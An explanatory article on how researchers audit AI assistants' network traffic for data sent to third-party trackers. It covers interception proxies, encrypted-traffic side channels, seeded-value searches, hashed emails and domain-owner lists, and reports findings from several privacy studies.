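# Auditing AI assistants by their network traffic: what a count of third-party requests can and cannot verify

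## What is a third-party-request census, and why use one on AI assistants?

A third-party-request census is a record of every request that a browser, browser extension or app sends during a test session, sorted by recipient. Auditors use it to count the outside companies that the software contacted and to see what each one received. Researchers devised the method for ordinary websites, many of which send data about their visitors to advertising and analytics companies. Since 2025 they have applied it to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that use a large language model to answer what people type. Auditors want to find out which companies other than the vendor, the company that runs the assistant, learn what the user typed or who the user is.

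### Requests, cookies and outside scripts

On the web, the browser always starts the exchange with a server, according to *Overview of HTTP* on MDN, a reference site for web developers run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The browser first requests the page's main document. It then reads that document and requests the scripts, layout rules, images and videos the page needs. Opening one page can set off dozens of requests, which may go to different companies.

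Kansas State University's *Request Format* describes each request as a stream of text with a fixed layout: a line describing the request, then headers, a blank line and an optional body. The address can also carry data. In the made-up address stats.example/collect?title=knee+pain, the text after the question mark is data for the recipient. Headers hold details such as the type of browser, the address of the page the user is on, and any cookies. A cookie is a short piece of text that a server asks the browser to store and send back with later requests, often a unique number that identifies the browser. The body holds whatever the user or the page submits, such as a form, a file or a prompt (the text a user types to an assistant).

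web.dev's *What is a third-party?*, a guide for developers, cites the HTTP Archive's survey of the web for the figure that around 95% of websites contain some outside content. How much the outside company learns depends on the kind of content. Loading an image from another server sends that server the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), usually the address of the page, and any cookie the server set earlier. An iframe, a complete document embedded in the page, receives the same information and can also ask the browser for further access. A script can learn much more because it runs with the same powers as the site's own code. It can read anything on the page, including cookies meant for the site alone, and send what it reads wherever its maker chooses. One outside script often loads others, so a site's owner may not know every company involved.

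If a company has content on many sites, the browser sends the company's cookie back to it from each one, and the company can build a history of that browser's visits. Some browsers now limit this tracking. According to MDN's *Third-party cookies*, Firefox keeps a separate store of third-party cookies for each site and Safari has similar protections, while Chrome still accepts them by default outside its private-browsing mode.

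### Who counts as a third party

To sort requests by recipient, an auditor needs a rule for deciding when two addresses belong to the same site. The usual rule is that they do if they share an eTLD+1. An eTLD, or "effective top-level domain", is an ending such as .com or .co.uk under which people can register names, and the "+1" is the name directly before it. MDN's *Site* gives the example of support.mozilla.org and developer.mozilla.org, which are one site because they share the eTLD+1 mozilla.org.

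One company can own many domains, so *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), an audit of chatbot websites, sorts recipients into three groups. A first party has the same eTLD+1 as the assistant. A platform party has a different eTLD+1 but the same owner, such as openai.com when the assistant is at chatgpt.com. A third party has a different eTLD+1 and a different owner.

A tracker is a third-party service that collects data for advertising, analytics or recording user behaviour. Many third parties, such as companies that deliver a site's fonts or process its payments, are not trackers. Counting every third party therefore overstates tracking.

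### From small crawls to a million sites

Early measurements covered small sets of popular sites. *Online Tracking* (Englehardt and Narayanan, 2016) credits much of the first insight to Krishnamurthy and Wills, who showed that the largest third-party organisations grew from a presence on 10% of top sites in 2005 to between 20% and 60% in 2008. Later researchers built tools to go faster. FourthParty, a Firefox add-on, recorded what a page did, but researchers had to automate the browsing themselves. Timothy Libert reached a million sites with a tool built on PhantomJS, a stripped-down browser. But when Englehardt and Narayanan compared PhantomJS with a full browser on the top 100 sites, it loaded about 30% fewer HTML files, largely because many sites did not serve it advertisements, which makes it a poor tool for counting advertisers.

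OpenWPM, the open-source program that the two Princeton researchers built instead, controls a full copy of Firefox and recovers when the browser crashes. It captures requests with an interception proxy, a program on the auditor's own machine that decrypts, records and re-encrypts traffic. A browser extension logs what scripts do inside the page, and a third component records changes to the cookies on disk.

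In January 2016 they used 20 such browsers in parallel to visit a list of the million most popular sites over 14 days. Each browser opened a homepage, waited until it had loaded or 90 seconds had passed, and moved on. It did not scroll, click or log in. Of the million sites, 917,261 responded, and the crawl generated over 90 million requests.

More than 81,000 third parties appeared on at least two sites, but only 123 of them appeared on more than 1% of sites. Google owned all of the top five and 12 of the top 20. The same crawl gives different counts of the companies present on more than 10% of sites, depending on how domains are grouped by owner. *Online tracking* names four in one passage (Google, Facebook, Twitter and an advertising exchange), and six, including Amazon and Oracle, when it uses published lists of which organisation owns which domain. Englehardt and Narayanan's web summary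 of the paper names only Google, Facebook and Twitter.

Englehardt and Narayanan counted a request as tracking if either of two public blocklists, EasyList and EasyPrivacy, would have blocked it. The same domain could therefore count as a tracker on one site and not on another. They thought the blocklists undercounted trackers, because compilers miss new ones, and that counting every third party would overcount them.

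A crawl of this design is very well suited to finding out which companies can recognise the same browser as it moves around the web. It detected scripts that identify a device by its technical quirks, as well as "cookie syncing", in which two trackers exchange the numbers they use for the same person. Of the 50 most common third parties, 45 synced cookies with at least one other. The crawl's counts were a lower bound, since the average number of third parties per site rose from 22 to 34 when the browser visited four inner pages as well as the homepage on the top 10,000 sites. The crawler also typed nothing and had no name, so the record could show which third parties were present on a page but very little about what a real person would have given away there.

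Publishing such counts has changed trackers' behaviour before. A 2014 study exposed canvas fingerprinting, which identifies a device by how it draws a hidden image. The most prominent trackers then largely stopped using it, which Englehardt and Narayanan attribute to the public backlash. The total number of domains using it still rose because more obscure companies adopted it.

### Forms of assistant, and the routes data can take

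People meet AI assistants in several forms, and each gives the software a different view of the user:

- A browser extension is an add-on to an ordinary browser. As Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, describe it, the extension runs code in the background, and that code can insert scripts into every page the user visits. The extension can therefore read pages that belong to other sites, such as a bank's or a hospital's. The ten extensions they audited had between 30,000 and 4 million installations each.
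- A chatbot website, such as chatgpt.com or claude.ai, is a page under the vendor's control. It receives what the user types or uploads there.
- A mobile app offers the same conversation outside the browser, and can contain tracking code of its own.
- An AI browser is a complete web browser with an assistant built in, which can read open pages and often act on them.
- An assistant built into an operating system works across the whole device.

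Whatever the form, data about the user can travel by four routes.

| Route | Example | Visible from the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Device to vendor | The browser sends a prompt to the vendor's server | Yes |
| Device to third party | An analytics script on the chat page sends the page's title to the analytics company | Yes |
| Vendor to model provider | The vendor's server passes the prompt to another company's language model | No |
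| Vendor to other companies | The vendor's server sends usage records to an advertising or logging company | No |

A census covers only the traffic that leaves the user's device, whether it goes to the vendor or to a third party. The auditor cannot observe what the vendor's server then does with a prompt, including any transfer to other servers. This problem predates AI assistants. Englehardt and Narayanan warned that cookie syncing lets trackers merge their data server to server, "hidden from public view". web.dev advises developers to treat as a third party anyone besides themselves who knows anything about their users, including companies that receive data only from the developer's server. Developers can apply that definition because they can inspect their own servers, but an outside auditor has to use a narrower one based on the addresses the device contacts.

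The difference between the two definitions matters a lot for assistants because the vendor often does not own the model that writes the reply. OpenRouter, for example, forwards prompts to many companies' models through a single interface. Duck.ai, the chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, also forwards prompts, after removing the user's IP address. Of the ten extensions that Vekaria and colleagues studied, nine sent the user's query to the vendor's own server, which could then call the chosen model. The exception, ChatGPT for Google, sent queries straight from the browser to chatgpt.com through the user's linked OpenAI account. Under both designs, an outside model provider can receive the prompt, but the auditor can record a third-party request to that provider only when the browser contacts it directly. A vendor can therefore have a shorter list of third parties than a competitor while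 sharing the prompt with just as many companies.

### Why a crawler cannot do this job

AI assistants are harder to crawl than homepages because they do little of interest until someone signs in and types, and both steps are hard to automate. OpenWPM had limited support for logging in to sites, using a Facebook account. In Vekaria and colleagues' audit of ten extensions, all but Perplexity's required a login. The researchers wanted a fresh account for each experiment so that information retained from one test could not affect the next, and they signed up with temporary email addresses. Some vendors accepted only Google or Apple accounts, and Google limits how many accounts one phone number can open. For those extensions, the team reused a single account and deleted its history between tests, but acknowledged that the vendor's server might have kept a copy.

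Unlike a homepage crawl, a census of chatbots also requires choosing a prompt. Jazlan and colleagues opened a fresh account on each of 20 chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic until the reply was complete. The phrase concerns a health matter and implies a location. Using the same prompt throughout makes the services comparable but leaves out whatever happens later in a conversation.

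Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2027), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, argue that the omission is serious because tracking scripts respond to events. A script may send one report when the page loads, before the chatbot has titled the conversation, and another when the user switches chats. The researchers tested 42 platforms by hand between 6 and 20 May 2026. In each session they created an account, submitted a prompt, submitted a different one in a new chat, and then switched back and forth between the two chats. On general-purpose chatbots that accepted registration by email, they repeated the session with a second email address from a different provider. Follow-up tests covered nine platforms that passed conversation text to trackers. Three of them did so only once the user opened an earlier chat, so a test that stopped at the first reply would have missed the sharing on all three.

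This labour limits the samples to ten extensions, 20 chatbots or 42 platforms, compared with 917,261 sites in the 2016 crawl. The research teams chose these products mainly for their popularity, and Bekos and colleagues excluded services without a free account as well as mobile and desktop apps. The results describe particular services during particular weeks, so they do not support a general rate for AI assistants in the way that the 2016 crawl supports one for popular homepages.

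In return, the auditor controls the prompt and the invented account holder's details, and so knows exactly which words to look for in the recorded traffic. These seeded values, such as a distinctive prompt, name or email address, let a census of assistants show what each company received, as well as which companies were present on the page.

### What a chat page holds

Jazlan and colleagues give two reasons why tracking matters more on a chatbot than on most websites. First, people tell chatbots about their health, relationships, money and state of mind. Their chats reveal what they are trying to find out, rather than just what they are reading, as on a news site, and usually contain more personal detail than a search query. Second, users are often logged in, because vendors reserve functions such as chat history and file uploads for account holders. A tracker may therefore be able to obtain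 a name and an email address, when on an ordinary page it might get only a cookie or an IP address. Vendors also have a growing commercial reason to allow trackers, now that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot carry advertising.

Analytics and advertising scripts routinely collect a page's title and address. On a shop's website, a title such as "Men's Running Shoes" reveals little about the visitor. Bekos and colleagues point out that chatbots commonly give each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises what the user asked. The same script, with the same settings, therefore collects a summary of a private question.

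Permission to load such scripts is widespread. A website can publish a Content Security Policy, which lists the outside addresses its pages may use. Bekos and colleagues found 56 third-party domains in Claude's policy and 66 in the policy of the chatbot You.com. Because a listed domain may never receive anything, the researchers then recorded the traffic itself.

They also describe how a tracker could link a conversation to the person who had it. A user signs up for a chatbot whose pages include the tracker's script, and the script sends the email address from the registration form to the tracker's server. Later the user asks about something personal, and the chatbot generates a title for the chat and adds it to the page. At the next event, such as a click on another conversation, the script reads the page again and sends the title to the same server. The tracker now has an email address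 and a summary of what its owner asked, and a shared cookie is enough to link the two.

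## How do auditors read an assistant's encrypted traffic, and what remains when they cannot?

Seeded values are useful only if the auditor can read the traffic that may contain them, and nearly all of that traffic is encrypted. HTTPS encrypts each web request between two computers using a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). How much an auditor can read depends mainly on where the traffic is recorded.

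### Four places to record

| Capture point | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The browser's own log | Full addresses, headers and bodies of the requests from the page under test | Other programs, and an extension's background requests unless the auditor records those separately |
| Interception proxy, with its certificate installed | Full requests and replies from every program that uses the proxy, including an extension's background requests | Programs that bypass the proxy or reject its certificate |
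| VPN app on a phone | Destination, time and size of every app's connections | Contents, unless the auditor adds interception |
| Router | Destination, time and size of connections from every device on the network | Contents, the program responsible, and anything sent over the mobile network |

A browser composes each request before encrypting it, so a log kept inside the browser needs no decryption. Developer tools can save such a log as a HAR (HTTP Archive) file. The file covers only the time the tools were recording, and Chrome omits cookies by default, which matters to an auditor looking for identity exposure. Bekos and colleagues instead used Puppeteer, a program that controls Chrome, to save the full address, cookies, headers and body of every outgoing request.

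The researchers could not tell from that record which action had caused a request. If a tracker received a conversation's title during a session with several prompts and clicks, any of those actions could have triggered the request. The researchers therefore repeated five kinds of interaction separately in VisibleV8, a modified version of Chromium (the open-source base of Chrome) that logs what each script does. Its logs can show a script reading the page's title before sending it, which a recording of network traffic cannot.

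Extensions need more care because their background code runs outside any page, and a browser tab's network log does not list that code's requests. An auditor who saves only the tab's HAR file can therefore miss much of what an extension sends. Vekaria and colleagues avoided this problem by passing all of Chrome's traffic through mitmproxy, a free interception proxy. They identified the background requests by their Origin header, which begins with "chrome-extension://" followed by the extension's identifier. Browsers do not attach that header to every request, so the rule may miss some.

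On phones, auditors often capture too much traffic, because proxies and access points record the whole device. *mopri* (2026), which presents a framework for analysing mobile apps, calls this "traffic mixing" and warns that other apps and system services can contaminate the results. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of 2,611 Android apps, researchers redirected only the traffic of the app under test. In *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026), a study of fertility apps, researchers could not reset their simulated phone between tests, so they first shut down every other app and then checked the log for stray traffic.

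### One encrypted connection, step by step

Suppose a chatbot's page contains a script that reports to a tracker at the made-up address stats.example. Without an auditor in the way, the connection goes as follows:

1. The browser looks up the numerical address of stats.example and contacts the server there.
2. It sends an opening message with a freshly generated public value for agreeing on a key, and usually the server's name in readable form.
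3. The server replies with a public value of its own. Each side combines the other's public value with a secret that it has kept, and both arrive at the same key. Someone who sees only the two public values cannot work the key out.
4. The server sends its certificate, a document in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular public key belongs to stats.example. It also signs the exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the certificate against its list of trusted authorities.
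5. The browser encrypts its request and sends it.

An auditor can read encrypted traffic by getting the browser to accept an interception proxy's certificate in place of the server's. The auditor creates a private certificate authority, adds it to the device's trusted list, and sets the browser to send its traffic through the proxy. When the browser connects to stats.example, the proxy presents a certificate for that name, signed by the auditor's authority. The browser accepts the certificate because the device trusts that authority. The proxy then opens its own encrypted connection to the real server. The two connections use different keys, so the proxy decrypts each request and encrypts it again before sending it on, and the auditor can read the request between those steps.

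If the auditor's authority is not on the list, the check fails. The browser shows a warning and holds back the request, while an app usually drops the connection. The auditor can instead let the original connection through, but then sees only encrypted data.

HTTPS protects data from people between the two ends of a connection. An auditor who controls the device is at one of those ends and can choose which certificate authorities it trusts, so a proxy can read the traffic without breaking the encryption or needing the vendor's cooperation. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved AI agents on company computers, describes fingerprints that identify the software library behind a TLS connection. A proxy's fingerprint may differ from Chrome's, so a server could in principle notice the audit and treat its traffic differently.

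The set-up needs only an ordinary laptop. In the instructions for their audit, Vekaria and colleagues tell readers to start mitmproxy, open a new Chrome profile that routes its traffic through the proxy, install its certificate, and check that readable traffic reaches the log file. They allow 30 minutes of manual testing and 15 minutes of manual analysis per extension for each of two experiments. They warn that the proxy may log a decrypted copy of everything the browser sends, and advise removing the certificate afterwards.

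### When decryption fails

Interception works well for websites and browser extensions because browsers accept authorities that the device's owner has added. Mobile apps are harder to inspect.

Since Android 7, released in 2016, apps have trusted only the certificate authorities that come with the system, not those the phone's user installs, unless the developer decides otherwise. An auditor who adds a certificate through the phone's settings can therefore read the traffic from a chatbot's website in Chrome, but usually not from the same company's app.

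Certificate pinning is stricter. The developer builds a particular certificate or key into the app, and the app refuses any other, even one signed by an authority on the system's list. Developers do this to protect users from impostors, but it also shuts out auditors.

An app can also encrypt a message itself before handing it to TLS. The body then stays unreadable after the proxy removes the TLS layer. This differs from compression or standard encoding, which an auditor can undo before searching for seeded values.

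Researchers get around these obstacles by changing the phone or the app. With full administrative control of a phone, they can add their certificate authority to the system's own list, as the fertility-app researchers did on a simulated Android 11 phone. To defeat pinning, they can alter the app's code before installing it, or change its certificate checks while it runs, as the study of 2,611 apps did on three physical phones. If the app encrypts its own messages, the auditor has to read them inside the app before encryption, which usually takes work specific to that app.

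These methods often fail. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026), a study of mental health apps, captured usable traffic from 20 apps but could decrypt it for only eight. For the other 12, the study could list the companies contacted but not what each had received. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) tried to run 16 apps. Three detected the simulated or modified phone and would not run. Seven of the remaining 13 crashed frequently but still yielded data.

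An audit's findings about what apps send may therefore come from fewer than half of its sample, and the apps whose traffic can be read are not a random selection. Developers who pin certificates may be more careful with data in general, or may have more to hide. Auditors cannot tell which from pinning alone, so they should not apply a rate found among the readable apps to the rest.

### What a router can still see

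Someone watching from the router without the decryption keys can usually tell which server a device contacts and when, how much data goes each way, and how the traffic is spaced over time. The device normally reveals the server's name both when it looks up the server's address and in the opening message of the TLS connection.

Two newer techniques close these leaks. Encrypted DNS hides the lookup from the router. Encrypted Client Hello hides the server's name in the opening message, leaving visible only a general name that belongs to the hosting company. With both in use, the router still sees the numerical address, but large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. An auditor might learn, for example, that an assistant contacted a Cloudflare server but not which Cloudflare customer received the data.

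An auditor who controls the device can often switch both techniques off in the browser, or record the names before the browser encrypts them. An app with its own built-in encrypted lookup service is harder to audit. Counting third parties from a router alone is becoming less reliable because several companies may look like one.

### How much can a small upload carry?

Size is the most useful clue for an auditor who cannot decrypt. In the ciphers that TLS now commonly uses, encryption hides the content of a message but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

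size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C,

where the plaintext is the message before encryption, the ciphertext is the message after it, and C is a small constant. The size of an upload therefore sets an upper limit on what the upload can contain.

Suppose an auditor opens a 100-kilobyte page with an AI extension running, and the router records one 600-byte upload to the vendor. Even compressed, the page is 20 kilobytes, about 33 times the size of the upload, so this request cannot have carried the whole page. It could still have carried the page's title, its address, an account number or a few sentences of text. If the page is public, the vendor may need only the address, since its server can fetch a copy. For a page behind a login, such as a bank statement, the server would normally need the content from the user's device.

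The limit applies to one request, and software can spread data over several. Thirty-four uploads of 600 bytes add up to 20,400 bytes, enough for the compressed page. The auditor should therefore add up all the uploads to all destinations during the session. If P is the compressed size of the page and u₁, u₂, … uₙ are the sizes of the uploads, the page cannot have left in full during the recording when

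u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ < P.

Delay weakens even this version, because an extension can store a page and send it an hour later, after the recording has ended. It can also combine many records into one upload. An auditor who keeps recording and sees a 300-kilobyte upload cannot tell from its size whether it contains the page, a picture, or a day's worth of error reports. The calculation also assumes that the extension sends a complete copy of the page. Software that sends only the text without the layout code, or a summary made on the device, needs far less than 20 kilobytes.

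An auditor can learn more by opening test pages of different sizes with the extension running. The pages can contain 10, 50 and 200 kilobytes of random characters, which hardly compress. If the uploads grow in step with the pages, the extension is very probably sending their content. If every upload stays at 600 bytes, the extension is not sending a full copy immediately. Padding the uploads with meaningless bytes can hide growth, but it cannot make more content fit into a small upload.

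### What the shape of traffic has revealed

Chatbots reveal more than most websites through the size and timing of their traffic because of how they deliver replies. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. An observer sees a series of encrypted messages whose sizes reflect the lengths of the tokens. In 2024 Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess sentences from sequences of token lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, they reconstructed 27% of replies and inferred the topic of 53%.

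Cloudflare responded by adding text of random length to each token, and some services send several tokens at a time, which hides the individual lengths. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested whether an observer could still recognise a topic. With the help of a language model, they wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering. They put each version to a model 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into groups) to pick out the money-laundering conversations, keeping back 20 of the 100 versions for the test.

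They repeated this for 28 models from major providers. Their score summarises the trade-off between catching the target conversations and raising false alarms; 100% is perfect, and guessing would give about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 models and between 71% and 94% for the other 11. According to the paper's text, 17 models exceeded 98%, but its results table shows only 12 clearly above that mark. Size usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral's large model, a classifier given only sizes reached 100%, while the best one given only timing reached 64%.

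A high score can still come with many false alarms when the topic is rare. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, which had scored 90%, about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations would be false alarms, even if the observer tried to catch only one target conversation in 20.

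The perfect results are less certain than they look. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation, that rate would produce two or three false alarms per target. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also describes the precision figures as projections, limited by the amount and variety of the test data.

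The researchers began reporting the problem to providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field called "obfuscation", filled with random text of varying length, to each piece of a streamed reply. Microsoft copied the idea, and Mistral added a similar field called "p". Some other providers declined to act or did not answer. All the results above predate the fixes.

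McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences, each on a version of GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Microsoft considers that, with its padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk. That is a judgement about what an attacker could do with the remaining signal, since a score of 92.9% is still far better than guessing.

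Assistants that use tools leave broader patterns, such as a pause while an outside service responds or a burst of data when an image arrives. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system built to recognise these patterns. The researchers studied 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people have set up for particular tasks. An automated browser chatted with each one, using prompts designed to trigger its special functions, and produced 7,311 traffic recordings. The researchers divided each recording into 1,800 time slices, counted the packets and bytes going each way in every slice, and trained a neural network on the counts.

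AgentPrint identified which of the 50 GPTs was in use with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines the share of identifications that were correct with the share of cases found, and its maximum is 1. The score fell to 0.848 when 166 unfamiliar GPTs were added to the test. It was 0.824 when AgentPrint could use only the traffic between the user and ChatGPT, so requests to third parties helped identify the GPT. Contacting an outside company can therefore reveal something to an eavesdropper even when the request contains no conversation text. AgentPrint also recognised what a GPT was doing, such as producing an image or calling an outside service, with an F1 score of 0.924 in the paper's main text and 0.889 in its appendix.

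The task was easier than it would be in ordinary use because Zhang and colleagues excluded GPTs that behaved like plain ChatGPT, discarded short text-only replies, and assumed the user talked to one GPT at a time.

The researchers also tried to infer people's occupations from the GPTs those people use. For 49 real participants, the system's top three guesses included the correct occupational group 69.1% of the time. But 33 of the 49 belonged to just three groups, so always guessing those three would have been right 67% of the time. The researchers did not record these participants' traffic either. They asked which GPTs the participants would use at work and simulated the errors AgentPrint would make. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an eavesdropper could learn someone's job this way. The results were stronger for simulated workers in occupations where language models are most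 useful, at 73.9% compared with about 52% for always guessing the three largest groups.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on plain conversations, recording 60,000 exchanges with ten models on their own server. A classifier identified the model from encrypted traffic alone with 97.7% accuracy. Using only the size and timing of the user's request, a classifier could also place a prompt in one of six categories, such as summarising or writing code, with 51.7% accuracy, against 16.7% for guessing. Much of that accuracy came from length, because requests to summarise a text were far longer than the others. When identifying models, the classifier only had to choose among ones it had already seen, and rewording the prompts cut its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%.

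### What this inference is worth to an auditor

These experiments show what an eavesdropper can learn about the topic of a conversation. An auditor typed the prompt and already knows the topic. The auditor wants to find out whether a tracker received the prompt, and none of the experiments tested that. They relied mostly on long streamed replies from the assistant to the user, whereas a report to a tracker is often a single short upload with little pattern to analyse.

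The method also takes a lot of work. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, it requires a recording point on the network path and a separately trained model for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or user that produced the traffic. A vendor accused of leaking prompts could reasonably reply that a classifier is sometimes wrong, but would find it much harder to dispute a decrypted request that contains the auditor's seeded value.

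Traffic shape is more useful for deciding what to investigate. If an app that resists decryption contacts an analytics company a second after every prompt, and the uploads grow with the length of the prompt, the auditor has good reason to spend days getting past the app's certificate pinning. The auditor could also look for effects outside the traffic, as researchers did when they checked whether conversations with smart speakers change the ads people see.

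The eavesdropping results also show that an internet provider, or a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, can learn something about a conversation without the assistant sending them any request. Neither would appear in a census of recipients, even if the auditor had decrypted all the traffic.

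## How does a recorded request come to be counted as a leak to a third party?

The recording of a test session is usually too long to read line by line. On the 25 general-purpose chatbots that Bekos and colleagues tested, each prompt triggered an average of 540 requests. The auditor therefore works in a fixed order, first decoding each request, then searching it for seeded values, finding out who owns the address it went to, classifying what that owner does, and counting.

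An invented assistant called Lark, at larkchat.example, can show what each step involves. The auditor opens an account as maya.ortiz@mail.example and asks, "Can I eat grapefruit if I take statins?" Lark replies and titles the chat "Grapefruit and statins". The browser makes five requests:

1. It sends the prompt to larkchat.example.
2. It sends the page's title to google-analytics.com.
3. It fetches a file from larkstatic.example.
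4. It sends a recording of the page to clarity.ms, which belongs to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay service: it records what a page displays and what the user does, so that the site's owner can play it back.
5. It sends a string of 64 letters and digits to analytics.tiktok.com.

### Decoding and searching the requests

Software rarely sends text exactly as the user typed it. Web addresses cannot contain spaces, so URL encoding replaces each space with "%20" or "+". Base64, which rewrites any data using 64 common characters, turns "statins" into "c3RhdGlucw==". Scripts may also compress long messages. Jazlan and colleagues first decompressed gzip and zlib data and decoded base64 and URL encoding. They then searched the resulting text, along with each request's address, headers and cookies.

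The researchers looked for content exposure, where another party received the prompt, the reply, keywords from the prompt, or the conversation's title, URL or identifier. They also looked for identity exposure, which covers names, email addresses, account numbers and cookies belonging to the chatbot's own site. Since every request reveals the user's IP address, they counted the IP address only when it appeared as a field in the request's body.

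The researchers also generated and searched for other forms that each value might take: upper-case and lower-case versions, several encodings, compressed copies, and hashes, which are fixed-length codes computed from the original. They took this method from *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), in which Vekaria, Demir and colleagues tested 105 websites that collect the details of people looking for health insurance. Vekaria's team also searched for combinations, such as text compressed with gzip and then encoded in base64.

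An auditor needs both to decode recorded requests and to search them for encoded forms of the seeded values. Base64 encodes three characters at a time, so a word's encoded form depends on where the word falls in the message. For example, "take statins" becomes "dGFrZSBzdGF0aW5z", which does not contain the code for "statins" alone. Searching for that code would miss the word, but decoding the whole message first would reveal it. A hash can't be decoded directly, so the auditor has to hash each seeded value and search for the result.

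Short search terms produce false matches. Jazlan and colleagues searched for keywords including "test", which also occurs in "latest", so someone has to read each match in context. Bekos and colleagues counted only complete prompts and complete titles, which avoids most accidental matches but leaves out fragments of either.

### Why a hashed email still identifies someone

The 64 characters that Lark's page sent to TikTok are the SHA-256 hash of the auditor's email address. A hash function always gives the same output for the same input, and the output does not obviously reveal the input. For example, MD5, a hash function with a shorter output, turns user@example.com into b58996c504c5638798eb6b511e6f49af on any computer.

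Advertising companies use this consistency to recognise people. According to TikTok's *How to set up Automatic Advanced Matching*, TikTok's script can pick up an email address that a site displays after the user logs in. The script hashes the address in the browser and sends the hash to TikTok, which uses it to link the visit to a TikTok user. TikTok can do this by hashing its own users' addresses and comparing the results. If a shoe shop's website sends the same hash, TikTok can tell that the same person visited the shop and used Lark.

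Capitalizing one letter of an email address changes its hash, so companies have to agree on a standard form for the address. Meta's *Advanced Matching*, a guide for website developers, specifies lower-case email addresses or "normalized" SHA-256 hashes. Auditors hash several versions of the address because they cannot assume that every script follows the standard.

A company that does not already know the address can often recover it from its hash by guessing. *Four cents to deanonymize* (Acar, Englehardt and Narayanan, 2018) estimates that around 5 billion email addresses exist. One rented Amazon machine could compute 450 billion MD5 hashes a second, so it could hash a complete list of them in about ten milliseconds. SHA-256 takes longer to compute than MD5, but hashing 5 billion addresses with it still requires little computation. No complete list is available, but data breaches and marketing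 lists supply hundreds of millions of addresses. The marketing company Datafinder charged four cents to recover an address and promised a 70% success rate.

A site can prevent matching by adding a salt, which is extra text combined with the address before hashing. The resulting hash won't match at a company that doesn't use the same salt, so advertisers who want to match people across companies cannot use salted hashes, as Acar points out in a reply below the article. This helps auditors, because they can normally compute any hash that an outside company can match.

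### What the search misses

In *Leaky Forms* (2022), Senol, Acar and colleagues used a crawler to visit 100,000 popular websites and type an email address into forms without submitting them, with a different address for each site. They then searched the recorded requests for these addresses, using a program that could recognise values under up to three layers of encoding or hashing. The search still missed some leaks, which they discovered when marketing emails arrived from companies it had not identified as recipients.

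The researchers read those companies' scripts to find out why. One script replaced each letter with another according to a fixed table, and others used an unusual compression format or a salted hash. The researchers could add all three methods to their program because the scripts converted the values in the browser, where their code could be read. The search cannot find values that a script encrypts for the recipient alone, and the same is true of apps that encrypt their own messages.

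A search for seeded words can also miss information whose wording has been altered. Suppose Lark's page sent an analytics company the label "heart medication" instead of the chat's title. The label reveals the subject of the conversation but contains none of the seeded words. If the page cut the title to "Grapefruit and st", a search for the complete title would fail, although a search for "grapefruit" would succeed. A script can also split a value across several requests, none of which matches on its own. The number of exposures a search finds is therefore a minimum.

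### Who owns the recipient, and what does it do?

An auditor who compared only eTLD+1s would count larkstatic.example as a third party, because it differs from larkchat.example. To avoid this error, the auditor needs to know that Lark's vendor owns both domains.

Two public lists match domains to their owners. Disconnect, a company that makes tracker lists used by Firefox and Microsoft Edge, traces owners through domain registrations, corporate records and technical evidence. DuckDuckGo compiles Tracker Radar by crawling popular sites and comparing the domains it finds with registration records and security certificates. Tracker Radar has one file for each domain and another for each owner. Google's file lists 479 domains, including google-analytics.com and doubleclick.net, the address of an advertising service.

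Bekos and colleagues assigned domains to owners using public records and vendors' documentation, then checked the assignments against both lists. Of the assignments, 88.9% matched both lists, 97.2% matched at least one, and none conflicted with either. The researchers report that only one domain remained unconfirmed. If that domain accounts for the missing 2.8%, the check covered 36 domains, 32 of which matched both lists. The study counted 153 tracker domains on general-purpose chatbots alone, so the check may have covered less than a quarter of them. Both lists also draw on registration records, so they could contain the same mistakes.

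After identifying a domain's owner, an auditor must still decide whether the recipient is a tracker. Jazlan and colleagues set out a rule based on the owner's main business. A domain counts as advertising if its owner runs an advertising platform, as analytics if the owner instead provides analytics, and otherwise as "other". Applied literally, the rule would put everything Google owns under advertising, but the researchers classified Google's services separately, with Google Analytics under analytics and Google Maps under "other".

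A count that covers only some categories of third party can miss a serious exposure. For example, the chatbot Genspark put the user's whole prompt into the address of an embedded Google map, and a count limited to advertising and analytics would omit that request. Bekos and colleagues likewise excluded payment processors, consent tools and companies that deliver files.

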